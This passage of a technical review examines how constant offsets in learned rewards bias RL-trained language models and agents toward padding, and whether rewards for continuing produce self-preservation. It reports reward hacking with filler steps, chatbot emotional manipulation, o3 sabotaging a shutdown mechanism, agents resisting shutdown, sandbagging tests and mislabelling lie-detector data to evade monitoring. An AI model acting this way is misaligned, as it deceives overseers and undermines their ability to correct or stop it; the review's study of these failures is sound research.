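For five of the methods, there is evidence that quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' repair, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve, including *ODIN*, improved the trained policy or the selected answers by some overall measure, but their evaluations did not track enough other features to rule out a shift. Evaluations of the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality. None of the evaluations measured the confidence of the resulting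 policy's answers.

Twelve of the corrections have direct evidence of benefit, which matters to a developer even if some bias has moved to other features, so these counts do not mean that the corrections failed. The standard is also hard to meet, because there is no agreed measure of "true quality" for open-ended requests and there are always more features to check. But any length correction should be checked for its effect on confidence, because qualifying a statement usually makes it longer.

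### What a convincing correction must report

A developer who claims to have removed length bias should compare a policy that uses the corrected reward with one that uses the original. The measure of quality must not depend on the reward model or share its preferences. Accuracy on open factual questions is a good choice, since it collapsed in the Llama experiment while multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Lamparth and colleagues also ask developers to report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, and to include results from at least two starting models of different origin, though their own GRPO experiment used only one.

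Researchers should report the correlation between score and length within prompts, because an overall correlation near zero can hide a new bias in either direction. They should also report the spread of scores before and after the correction, so that readers can tell whether a policy changed because the bias was gone or because the reward had become weaker relative to the drift penalty.

Bu and colleagues' results imply that developers also need separate results for prompts where people want a long answer, because average scores don't show quality on those prompts. If quality falls there or overall, the developer can repeat the test with the correction at partial strength. If quality improves at half strength, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something that made the answers good.

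## Rewards summed over reasoning steps and conversation turns

Adding a constant to every score from a reward model is harmless when each answer gets a single score. It matters when developers sum scores over the steps of a solution, the turns of a conversation or the actions of an agent, because the model being trained then influences how many scores are added.

### Scoring each reasoning step

A *process reward model* scores each step of a written solution, while an *outcome reward model* scores the solution as a whole. Developers train a process reward model on steps labelled right or wrong. Human labels are expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that the most widely used set needed 800,000 labels to cover 12,000 problems. A cheaper method has a language model continue the solution several times from a given step, and counts the step as right if any continuation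 reaches the correct answer. The trained model typically outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step is right.

Suppose a developer uses the sum of the scores of all reasoning steps as the reward. Five good steps at 0.9 each total 4.5, while twenty filler steps at 0.5 each total 10. If the developer first subtracts 0.5 from every score, the totals become 2 and 0, and the good solution gets the higher reward.

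The labels determine the level of these scores, whereas comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine the level of a learned reward. A score of 0.5 means the step has an even chance of being right. The sum counts that step as half a point of reward, which an even chance of being right doesn't justify.

### Padded solutions

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added such a sum to a reward for correct final answers. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics questions, with a weight of 5 on a correct answer and 1 on each step's score. At those weights, the five good steps above would receive a total of 9.5 if they led to the correct answer, which is less than the 10 that filler would receive even with a wrong answer.

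The model's solutions grew much longer, with many more steps. In one example, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The model then kept adding steps that consisted of an emoji or a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing". The filler steps shown scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the return for the whole solution reached 146.42. Gao and colleagues conclude that the process reward model can't reliably identify meaningless steps as poor. In this example it did give them low scores, but those scores were positive, so each of these steps still increased the return.

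An outcome reward model in the same set-up did not cause this growth, which suggests that summing the rewards did. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the trained model always outputs its most likely next token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus one outcome score | 30.6% |
| Plus summed step scores, after one pass through the questions | 11.2% |
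| Plus normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
| Plus normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
| Plus capped step scores | 30.3% |
| Plus differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Plus both repairs | 31.4% |

### Two repairs that remove the offset

The first repair, called Clip, subtracts a threshold η (eta) from each score and caps the result at zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0).

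With η = 0.8, the five good steps earn a total of 0 and the twenty filler steps earn a total of −6. The cap prevents any step from adding to the return. With subtraction alone, each extra step at 0.9 would still add 0.1.

Clip can make the model stop too soon because it makes every reward from the process model zero or negative. Suppose a hard problem needs ten steps that each score 0.7. With the same threshold, these steps reduce the total reward by 1. A correct answer worth 5 easily makes up for this loss if the model usually succeeds, but not if it succeeds only one time in ten.

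The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step receives its full score and the last step receives nothing from the process model. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the first step's score, because the second and third scores cancel. Adding a constant c to every score therefore raises the total by c for any solution with two or more steps. The same cancellation occurs in potential-based shaping when the final potential is zero.

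Both repairs prevented the collapse, but the process scores then added little. Across six models with at most 7 billion parameters, using the two repairs together raised accuracy on MATH by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points over the correct-answer reward alone for five models and lowered it by 0.4 points for the sixth.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of step scores with the minimum. Developers already used the worst step's score to choose among finished solutions, reasoning that one wrong step is enough to spoil a proof or a calculation. In training, each step up to the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive zero. Five steps scored 0.9 each then earn 0.9, and twenty scored 0.5 each earn 0.5. An extra step can lower the result but never raise it.

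They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both the sum and the minimum of the step rewards. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The resulting model's five scores average 48.3%, although the paper gives 49.3%. A model trained only on checked final answers had the same 48.3% average. Combining the minimum with checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, mostly because the score on one benchmark, AMC23, rose from 60% to 82.5%.

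The collapse under the summed reward happened because the model learned to write preliminary reasoning and skip the actual calculation, not because it simply padded its answers. Preliminary reasoning scored well, while attempts at the calculation often scored badly. With summing, good scores for preliminaries could outweigh bad scores elsewhere.

The minimum did not stop the model from exploiting the process reward model either. Around training step 270, process rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. In this kind of failure, the model writes "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model scores each step without access to later ones, so its scores don't reflect the missing solution. The minimum also favours very short answers, because each further step is another chance of a low score. The benchmark results come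 from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect this later decline.

### How averages and baselines change the number of steps

When step scores are averaged, the constant's contribution no longer depends on length, but padding can still raise the average. If a solution has four steps and one is wrong, 75% of its steps are correct. Splitting the three correct steps into nineteen raises the share to 95% without fixing the error. Rahman and colleagues saw this kind of padding with a reward that gave a weight of 0.4 to the share of correct steps and 0.6 to an overall verdict on the solution. Their model broke simple operations into needless sub-steps, and this reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four they tried, below that of a reward based on the verdict alone.

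The table compares the rules on three imaginary solutions. The last one repeats a correct and high-scoring final sentence fifteen times.

| Rule | Five steps at 0.9 | Twenty steps at 0.5 | Five steps at 0.9, then fifteen at 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 4.5 | 10 | 18.75 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Clip, η = 0.8 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

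Gao and colleagues found a weakness in averaging rewards by padding solutions with copies of their last sentence. With enough copies, both averaging and a penalty per step ranked the padded solution above the original.

Other choices push the model toward too few steps. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step from each step's reward. If that average is 0.1, a solution with a total reward of 0.5 ends up at 0 if it has five steps and −0.5 if it has ten. This negative offset led the model to put everything into one enormous step. Rahman and colleagues got the same result from a method that divides each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step then earns 1 in a one-step solution but only 0.1 in a ten-step one, which favors fewer steps because the method compares steps across solutions.

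These studies agree that the rule for combining step scores can change how many steps a model writes. They all concern mathematics, where researchers can check the final answer and notice when the process reward stops tracking correctness.

### Scores added over a conversation

Chatbot developers usually score each reply on its own. Knox and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to setting γ to 0 between turns, so training ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. To take later turns into account, a developer has to combine the scores from different turns, and the arbitrary constant in each score then matters. If a typical reply happens to score +2, a chatbot trained on the sum gains 2 by asking another question before it answers, but if a typical reply scores −2, it gains by ending the conversation.

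*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a multi-turn experiment that used the mean score of the chatbot's replies instead of the sum. With a mean, adding a constant to each reply's score changes every conversation's score by the same amount, whatever its length. The chatbot still exploited the reward model, for example by asking several questions in one reply, as it had in single-turn training. Averaging therefore does not fix errors in the individual scores.

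### Learning a reward from users who keep talking

A reward model can also learn to favour longer conversations directly from its labels. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a model to do this on purpose for Chai Research's chatbot app. They labelled a reply 1 if the user went on to send at least K more messages and 0 otherwise. For a conversation with N replies, where N is larger than K, these labels add up to N − K. Up to a constant, this equals the return from a reward of +1 per turn, a survival bias that depends only on the conversation's length.

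The researchers trained small reward models on up to 24 million replies. They used best-of-N selection, usually with four candidate replies, instead of reinforcement learning. In tests on live users, a reward model trained on 12 million replies increased the average conversation length by 51% compared with the same chatbot without it. Another, trained to predict whether the user would ask for a different reply, increased the average by 21%.

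A separate experiment followed new users for 30 days. It compared three reward models against using none and measured *retention*, the share of users still active on a given day.

| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
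| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continued conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Rewarding replies that users accepted barely lengthened conversations but produced a retention gain roughly twice as large. The difference between the two gains is about twice their combined margin of error, so it is probably real. Some of the extra conversation under the first reward may therefore have had little value for users. Length also depends on things unrelated to what the chatbot writes. Adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by about 3%.

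Retention is a better sign of value than length, but it still measures use. People return to a service because it helps them, but also because they find it hard to stop. To distinguish valued conversations from prolonged ones, researchers would need to ask users later whether the time was well spent, or check whether they got what they came for. The app collected star ratings, but 84% were the maximum of four stars, so they do little to distinguish good conversations from adequate ones.

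A label based on whether the user continues a conversation can reward manipulation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 responses from companion chatbots to farewells such as "I think I'll log off now", sent after short simulated conversations. It sorted the manipulative responses into six types, one of which implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot emotionally. If a user stays to answer such a message, the label counts it as a success. The messages alone do not show what reward, if any, produced them.

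There is much less evidence on summed scores in conversation than in mathematics. Irvine and colleagues selected replies one at a time, and the 2026 multi-turn experiment used a mean, so neither result shows how much a summed score would lengthen conversations. Reinforcement learning could have a larger effect than choosing among four replies, because it can train a chatbot to write replies that the original would almost never write.

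### Rewards for each turn of an agent

A language model agent works through a task in turns, each time taking an action, such as a search or a command, and reading the result. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) distinguishes between a reward only for the outcome, a reward for each turn, and a single delayed reward that merges the two. If the merged reward is a sum over turns, it includes any offset once per turn, even though it appears as one score per run.

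In the most direct test, *FrameThinker* (2025) gave an agent a reward of 0.2 for every turn. The agent answers questions about long videos by choosing which frames to look at. The average number of turns first rose to more than three, as expected from a positive offset, but then training collapsed and the number of turns plunged. This happened in two versions of the experiment, at around step 270 in one and step 170 in the other. One of the versions gave the bonus only under a condition. An offset determines which behaviour would score highest, but unstable training may not produce that behaviour.

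Paying for progress instead of turns avoids the offset. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks across phone-style applications. Each task comes with automatic checks, for example that an alarm is set for the right time. The training program runs the checks after every turn and pays

reward = 0.5 × (share of checks passed now − share passed before).

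The summed reward depends only on the share of checks passed at the start and the end, so extra turns alone add nothing. A turn that only looks something up gets zero reward, and the rewards for undoing and redoing the same change sum to zero. A separate reward of 1 for full success ensures that every success scores higher than every failure. Models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters completed 72%, 78% and 79% of the standard test tasks when trained with this method, compared with 66%, 73% and 75% when trained with GRPO and an outcome reward alone.

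Discounting reintroduced a length preference, this time for shorter runs. At γ = 0.95, a final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.63 at the first turn of a ten-turn run and to 0.38 at the first turn of a twenty-turn run. Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". With discounting, the two smaller models' runs were 9% and 20% shorter than under GRPO, and the three models' completion rates fell to 68%, 68% and 65%. Completion fell mainly on medium and hard tasks, where the agent needed the steps it had learned to skip.

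*IterResearch* (2025) treats the same effect as an advantage. At its γ of 0.995, the third step of a successful five-step run earns 7.8% more than the third step of a successful twenty-step run, which encourages the agent to avoid redundant searches. The two views are compatible because a discount of 0.995 is much milder, and the effect of discouraging extra steps depends on whether those steps were needed.

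Longer runs don't by themselves show that a reward is faulty. *TRACE* (2026) rewards a search agent when a turn makes the correct answer easier to predict. Its agents lengthened their runs earlier in training than agents rewarded only for the outcome. The paper suggests that early long runs often gather useful information but still end in a wrong answer, so an outcome reward discourages the whole run.

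Run length can also affect training when there are no per-turn rewards to sum. Many training programs split a run into one example per turn. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) describes a task on which the same agent succeeded in one run of 14 turns and failed in another of 50. If every example counts equally, the failed run has about 3.6 times as much influence on training as the successful one. This difference comes from the number of examples rather than their rewards, so subtracting a constant from the reward model's scores would not remove it.

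## Whether a reward for continuing amounts to a drive for self-preservation

An agent that receives a positive reward offset at every turn gains by prolonging its run. Switching the agent off ends the run, so a faulty learned reward could in principle give it a reason to resist shutdown. An offset alone is not enough to support that conclusion, however, and agents can also resist shutdown for unrelated reasons.

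### Three reasons to avoid shutdown

An agent that receives a reward for continuing loses that reward whenever an episode ends, whatever its task. With an offset of c per step and a discount factor of γ, it loses c/(1 − γ) in discounted reward at termination.

*Instrumental self-preservation* means staying on in order to achieve something else. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an agent with an objective will resist attempts to switch it off. How long it has reason to resist depends on the objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent sent to fetch a coffee needs to survive only until it has done so, while an agent with broader goals has reason to survive for much longer.

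*Copied self-protection* comes from a language model's training text, and fine-tuning on suitable text is enough to produce it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained a model on written answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. Another model then questioned it for up to eight turns in scenarios about shutdown, replacement and deactivation. In one scenario, the trained model played a university's help-desk assistant during an account migration. A judge model scored its self-preservation at 8 out of 10 because it clearly argued for its own continuation, though it did not refuse or deceive anyone.

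Changing the sign of the offset would help distinguish a reward for continuing from instrumental self-preservation. Suppose an operator can switch an agent off at any time, after which it receives zero reward. One agent has no task and receives only the offset. A second agent receives the offset and also has a task that takes 20 steps, gives a reward of 10 and then ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth about 8.3 at the start, and 20 steps of an offset c are worth 18.2c.

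| Offset per step | Agent with no task | Agent with a task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.2 | Always avoids shutdown | Always avoids shutdown and never finishes |
| 0 | Has no preference | Avoids shutdown until it finishes |
| −0.2 | Accepts shutdown at once | Avoids shutdown until it finishes |
| −0.5 | Accepts shutdown at once | Accepts shutdown at once |

With an offset of −0.2 per step, only the agent with a task still avoids shutdown. The test works only if the negative offset is small, because below about −0.45 the total penalty over the 20 steps outweighs the value of finishing, and both agents accept shutdown.

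Researchers can also ask an agent to shut down just after it completes its task. By then, an agent with a narrow task has no unfinished work to protect, but one with a positive offset still loses reward by shutting down. Copied self-protection may not respond to either change because it does not depend on the reward, although further training could weaken it.

### How far the theory supports instrumental self-preservation

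*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the instrumental argument into a theorem. Suppose an agent can settle in one of three rooms forever or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. It maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so it chooses the state with the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18. With ten rooms, avoiding shutdown is optimal in 10 out of 11 arrangements.

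The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent following an optimal policy. "Most reward functions" means most rearrangements of the same rewards among the states, which may differ from most rewards that a designer would write. The shutdown result concerns average reward. Turner and colleagues have related results for discounted rewards, but those require symmetries that few environments have. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports later extensions to some suboptimal policies and to agents with learned goals.

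In this model, shutdown has its own reward, as each room does, so adding a constant to every state raises the reward for shutdown too and changes no choice. The constant can change choices if a learning algorithm fixes the reward after termination at zero. Avoiding shutdown is then best in every arrangement if every room has a positive reward, and in none if every room has a negative reward. An offset is therefore a separate cause of shutdown avoidance that does not depend on counting possible rewards.

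In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises the counting by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents really would go, designers could easily use Dreamland in place of shutdown. But if agents would recognise Dreamland as another form of shutdown, we can predict little about their behaviour from the number of states.

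Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, and that rearranging those rewards describes different agents. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely in practice than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no such general aim can rank all the options an agent might face. These objections do not refute the coffee example, because an agent that has to finish a particular task does need to stay on until the task is done.

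### The argument in four premises

To get from a reward for continuing to an AI system that resists its operators takes four premises:

1. Under the learned reward, continuing is worth more than ending.
2. The agent could influence the ending during training.
3. Training produced a policy that tracks the value of continuing, and not just a narrow habit that happened to earn reward.
4. The tendency carries over from the end of a training episode to shutdown in deployment.

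An offset can cause hovering or padding even if the policy has learned only a habit or behaves this way only on the training task, but resistance to shutdown requires all four conditions.

### The value of continuing

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the clearest theoretical result on how reward affects an agent's attitude to its own death. Martin and colleagues studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities AIXI assigns to everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, since a dead agent observes nothing.

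They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death in this sense is equivalent to an absorbing state with a reward of zero. Nobody has to write the zero into the agent, because after death there are no more rewards to add up.

The effect is clearest in a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, this agent avoids any action that means certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore makes the agent seek death instead of avoiding it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes deliberately giving AI systems the goal of being shut down, and discusses the objection that they would manipulate people into shutting them down.

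The result covers only certain death, so an agent with positive rewards may still accept a risk of death. At γ = 0.99, a safe life at 0.5 per step is worth 50. A life at 1 per step with a 0.5% chance of death at each step is worth about 67, so the agent chooses the more dangerous life. Martin and colleagues also warn against assuming that all agents will behave like theirs, which no computer could run.

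Group-relative methods such as GRPO subtract the group's average reward from each run's reward. This cancels a constant added once per run, but it cancels a constant added at every turn only if all runs in the group have the same number of turns. Suppose four equally good runs last 10, 10, 20 and 20 turns and collect 0.1 per turn. Their totals are 1, 1, 2 and 2, with an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the short runs get an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1. An offset of 0.001 per turn would give the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. A small offset matters less when runs also differ in quality.

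A single reward for the outcome has no per-turn offset, but training on it can still reinforce shutdown avoidance. Suppose eight runs encounter a shutdown notice, and the grader checks only whether the task was finished. Two runs disable the notice, finish the task and earn 1, while the other six comply and earn 0. GRPO gives the two runs an advantage of about +1.73 and the six about −0.58, so training reinforces disabling the notice as a means to success. This is instrumental self-preservation, and correcting an offset would not prevent it.

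### Influence over the ending

A reward for continuing can teach an agent to avoid an ending only if the agent's actions affect when that ending comes. If every step has a 1% chance of ending the episode whatever the agent does, the agent can't learn to avoid the stop. It may still give less weight to distant rewards, because the random stop works like lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.98.

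The agent or its learning algorithm also needs evidence about what causes episodes to end. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI, which must learn about its environment, gradually becomes convinced that it will not die. It only observes histories in which it survived, so its estimate of the danger on its actual path falls toward zero even if the danger is real. It can still expect death from an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff. Ordinary training avoids this problem by running thousands of episodes and recording how each one ended.

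In the emergency-stop experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, a simulated spacecraft learned to avoid stops that carried no penalty, at the expense of landing, because the researchers had recorded each stop as a termination instead of a truncation. Under the theory above, this mistake leads an agent to avoid stops only if the later rewards it loses are positive in total. If the total were negative, the same mistake should draw the policy toward the stops, so repeating the experiment with a negative total would be a good test of the explanation.

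Other runs on the same task show how an agent can avoid being stopped without doing what the supervisor wants. In these runs, a stop carried a penalty and occurred when the spacecraft descended too quickly near the ground. Policies trained only to avoid stops learned to keep away from the ground, where they could have been stopped, while policies that also had to stay close to the original policy learned to land.

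An agent can learn to stay alive even without influencing how any episode ends. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings, and the agent never acts during training. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recordings of Hopper, the one-legged robot, after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often performed much better than the policies that had produced the recordings, and they kept the robot upright for longer. Similar effects appeared with several other algorithms and on dozens of datasets.

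Li and colleagues trace this "survival instinct" to two causes. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, which means they assume the worst about situations missing from the recordings. The recordings are also biased, because people tend to cut a run short when it goes wrong. In a small grid world, for example, runs that touched lava stopped early, while the others continued. The pessimistic algorithm treated a short recording as having the lowest possible return, so it favoured behaviour that led to long ones.

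The sign test is evidence against an offset in the rewards as the reason the robot stayed up. The random rewards average 0.5 per step, so they alone could encourage an agent to stay up. But zero rewards give no such encouragement, and negating a reward that favours staying up should have made the robot fall. The algorithm's pessimism has much the same effect as a penalty for ending the episode, and someone who saw only the robot's behaviour could easily mistake it for the effect of a learned reward.

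A language model's influence over how an episode ends depends on its training environment. A chatbot decides when to end its answer, but nothing it writes in ordinary training prevents an operator from switching it off. An agent with access to files and commands could have more influence, for instance by editing the script that stops its run. Developers who train such agents can check the recorded runs for cases where the agent interfered with the ending.

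### A tracked value or a narrow habit

A policy can earn a reward without pursuing it. The arm that hovers just short of the block may have learned to value continuing, or only to stop at a certain distance. A researcher could test this by changing the rules so that touching the block no longer ends the episode but failing to press a button does. A policy that tracked the value of continuing, and had information about the new rule, would press the button and no longer avoid the block, while a policy that had only learned to stop at a certain distance would keep hovering.

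In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can take actions that reliably bring high reward without any internal concept of reward, citing a 2022 argument by Turner. They mention an agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin, but that learned to run to the right instead. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular model aims at reward, and they devised one.

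The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards. In each set of documents, users or developers wanted something different from what the grader rewarded, so a model that ignores the grader should follow the users or developers in both cases. The more the copies instead do what their grader supposedly rewards, the more the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about reward. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve a statement in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

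They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could break that promise to complete its work.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents claim the grader rewards completing the task | 40% | 87% |
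| Documents claim the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its responses to conflicts between other parties changed little. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

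These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce policies that track reward, at least on some tasks, so the claim that trained models never aim at reward is too sweeping. But tracking reward is different from tracking survival. A model that seeks reward would prolong its run if it believed the grader rewarded length, and would shut down promptly if it believed the grader rewarded that. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model may seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In that case, self-preservation would be a cause of the reward-seeking rather than a result.

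The same method could test directly whether an agent tracks the value of continuing. Researchers could use documents to persuade one copy that graders favour long runs and another that they favour short ones. If the copies responded differently to a request to stop, the agent's willingness to stop would depend on what it believed about reward. The result might vary by setting, since a model that reasons about graders in coding tasks may not do so in conversation.

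### From training episodes to deployment

In deployment, shutdown may look nothing like the end of a training episode. A chatbot ends an answer many thousands of times during training, and length bias only makes it write more before it does. For that training to make the chatbot resist shutdown, it would have to treat a message about deactivation as the same kind of event as the end of its answer. The two events are more alike for robots, because an emergency stop can look the same in training and in use.

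*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. RLHF changes many things at once, so the finding does not show that rewards for length or survival caused this preference. The 2026 paper also warns that a model's choice to keep running in a test does not demonstrate a motive to preserve itself.

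Later studies gave models a chance to act. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. While working through a series of math problems, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes interfered even when its instructions were to allow the shutdown.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that unclear instructions could explain this. They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the message, so looking around first counted as a failure.

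| Version | Runs with immediate compliance |
| --- | --- |
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. When Gemini did not comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. Google DeepMind concludes that this test provides little evidence of a drive to survive, though it does not rule out a mild preference. The DeepMind researchers also tried Palisade's own clarified instructions and confirmed that they worked less well.

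In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that the model may well have recognised shutdown as an obstacle to its goals but given priority to explicit instructions. On this view, developers can write instructions against the bad behaviours they foresee, but they can't foresee them all. Another participant accepted that the model avoided shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, but saw no evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation. Both could agree that the behaviour was instrumental in a narrow sense.

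The version with a late shutdown matters most for the question of offsets. A policy that valued every further step would have a reason to resist shutdown even after completing its task. All three models complied every time. This is evidence against a strong preference for continuing in those models, but they might still have a weak one that does not override an instruction.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of situations, using 15 models from six developers and 142 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, a person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, give up access or report its own fault. Judge models scored the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules checked its tool use to see whether the step had happened. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini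 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the episodes with self-preservation, the person never got the outcome they needed.

Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by what the agent does, whatever its reason, so their total includes behavior with several causes. In some cases the agent hands the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable. Claude Haiku 5.5, which had one of the highest rates, did this in 43% of its cases. Agents that showed self-preservation gave reasons about what would happen to them in 37% of cases, their task in 30%, and the interests of other people in 19%.

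The most informative comparisons keep the decision the same and change what depends on it.

| Decision and measure | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector (deceptive ones mislabelled) | It will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor a peer or a human: 7% |
| Take a knowledge test (wrong answers on purpose) | A high score leads to replacement and deletion: 24% | A high score has no such consequence: 5% |
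| Uninstall itself and delete its memory (self-preservation) | The memory holds a clinic's only notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |
| Make a cost cut (resistance) | The cut removes the agent: 51% | The cut removes an ordinary tool: 64% |

The lie detector and the knowledge test show agents acting against a change because it affects them, but the clinic's notes and the cost cut show that much apparent self-preservation protects something else. Awareness of being tested probably explains little of this behavior, since telling agents that the scenario was an evaluation reduced the rate only from 68% to 60%.

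An offset explains the pattern poorly. It rewards further steps, so agents should resist shutdown most. They resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, in 69% of episodes. Accepting shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode did halve the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome, from 24% to 12%. An offset could explain that, because a restricted agent keeps running, but so could instrumental or copied self-preservation.

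Two further findings fit copied behaviour better than an offset. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, possibly because they had learned the pattern from human data. An offset rewards only the agent's own steps. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the same replacement decision twice, once in the role of the deployed system and once as its possible successor. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models' verdicts changed with the role. Since the prompt assigns the role, the bias can't simply reflect a value the model learned to place on its own training episodes.

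These shutdown tests varied instructions, roles and scenarios, but none varied a reward for length or survival during training, so they can't show whether such a reward caused the resistance. Zhang and colleagues leave its origins to future work. A direct test would be to train three copies of one agent with a small positive, zero or negative reward per turn, then ask each to shut down both before and after it completes a task. If only the copy with the positive reward resisted after completion, the effect of that reward would have carried over to shutdown. The researchers would first have to check that the reward had changed the length of the agent's runs as intended, since the agent in *FrameThinker* took fewer turns when rewarded for each one.

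## Rewards designed to be neutral about when an episode ends

Researchers have proposed several ways to train an agent so that it gains nothing by preventing or hastening a stop. These methods can be compared using one example. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each step of work, and the work never runs out. An operator has a 50% chance of pressing a stop button after the first step, and never presses it later. The agent can spend the first step disabling the button, but it earns nothing for that step.

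With γ = 0.99, uninterrupted work is worth 100. If the learning algorithm treats the stop as a termination, the two options are worth

work first: 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 100 = 50.5

disable first: 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.

The agent disables the button even though its reward contains no offset. A positive offset of c per step widens the gap from 48.5 to 48.5 + 49.5c.

### Counting a stop as a cut-off

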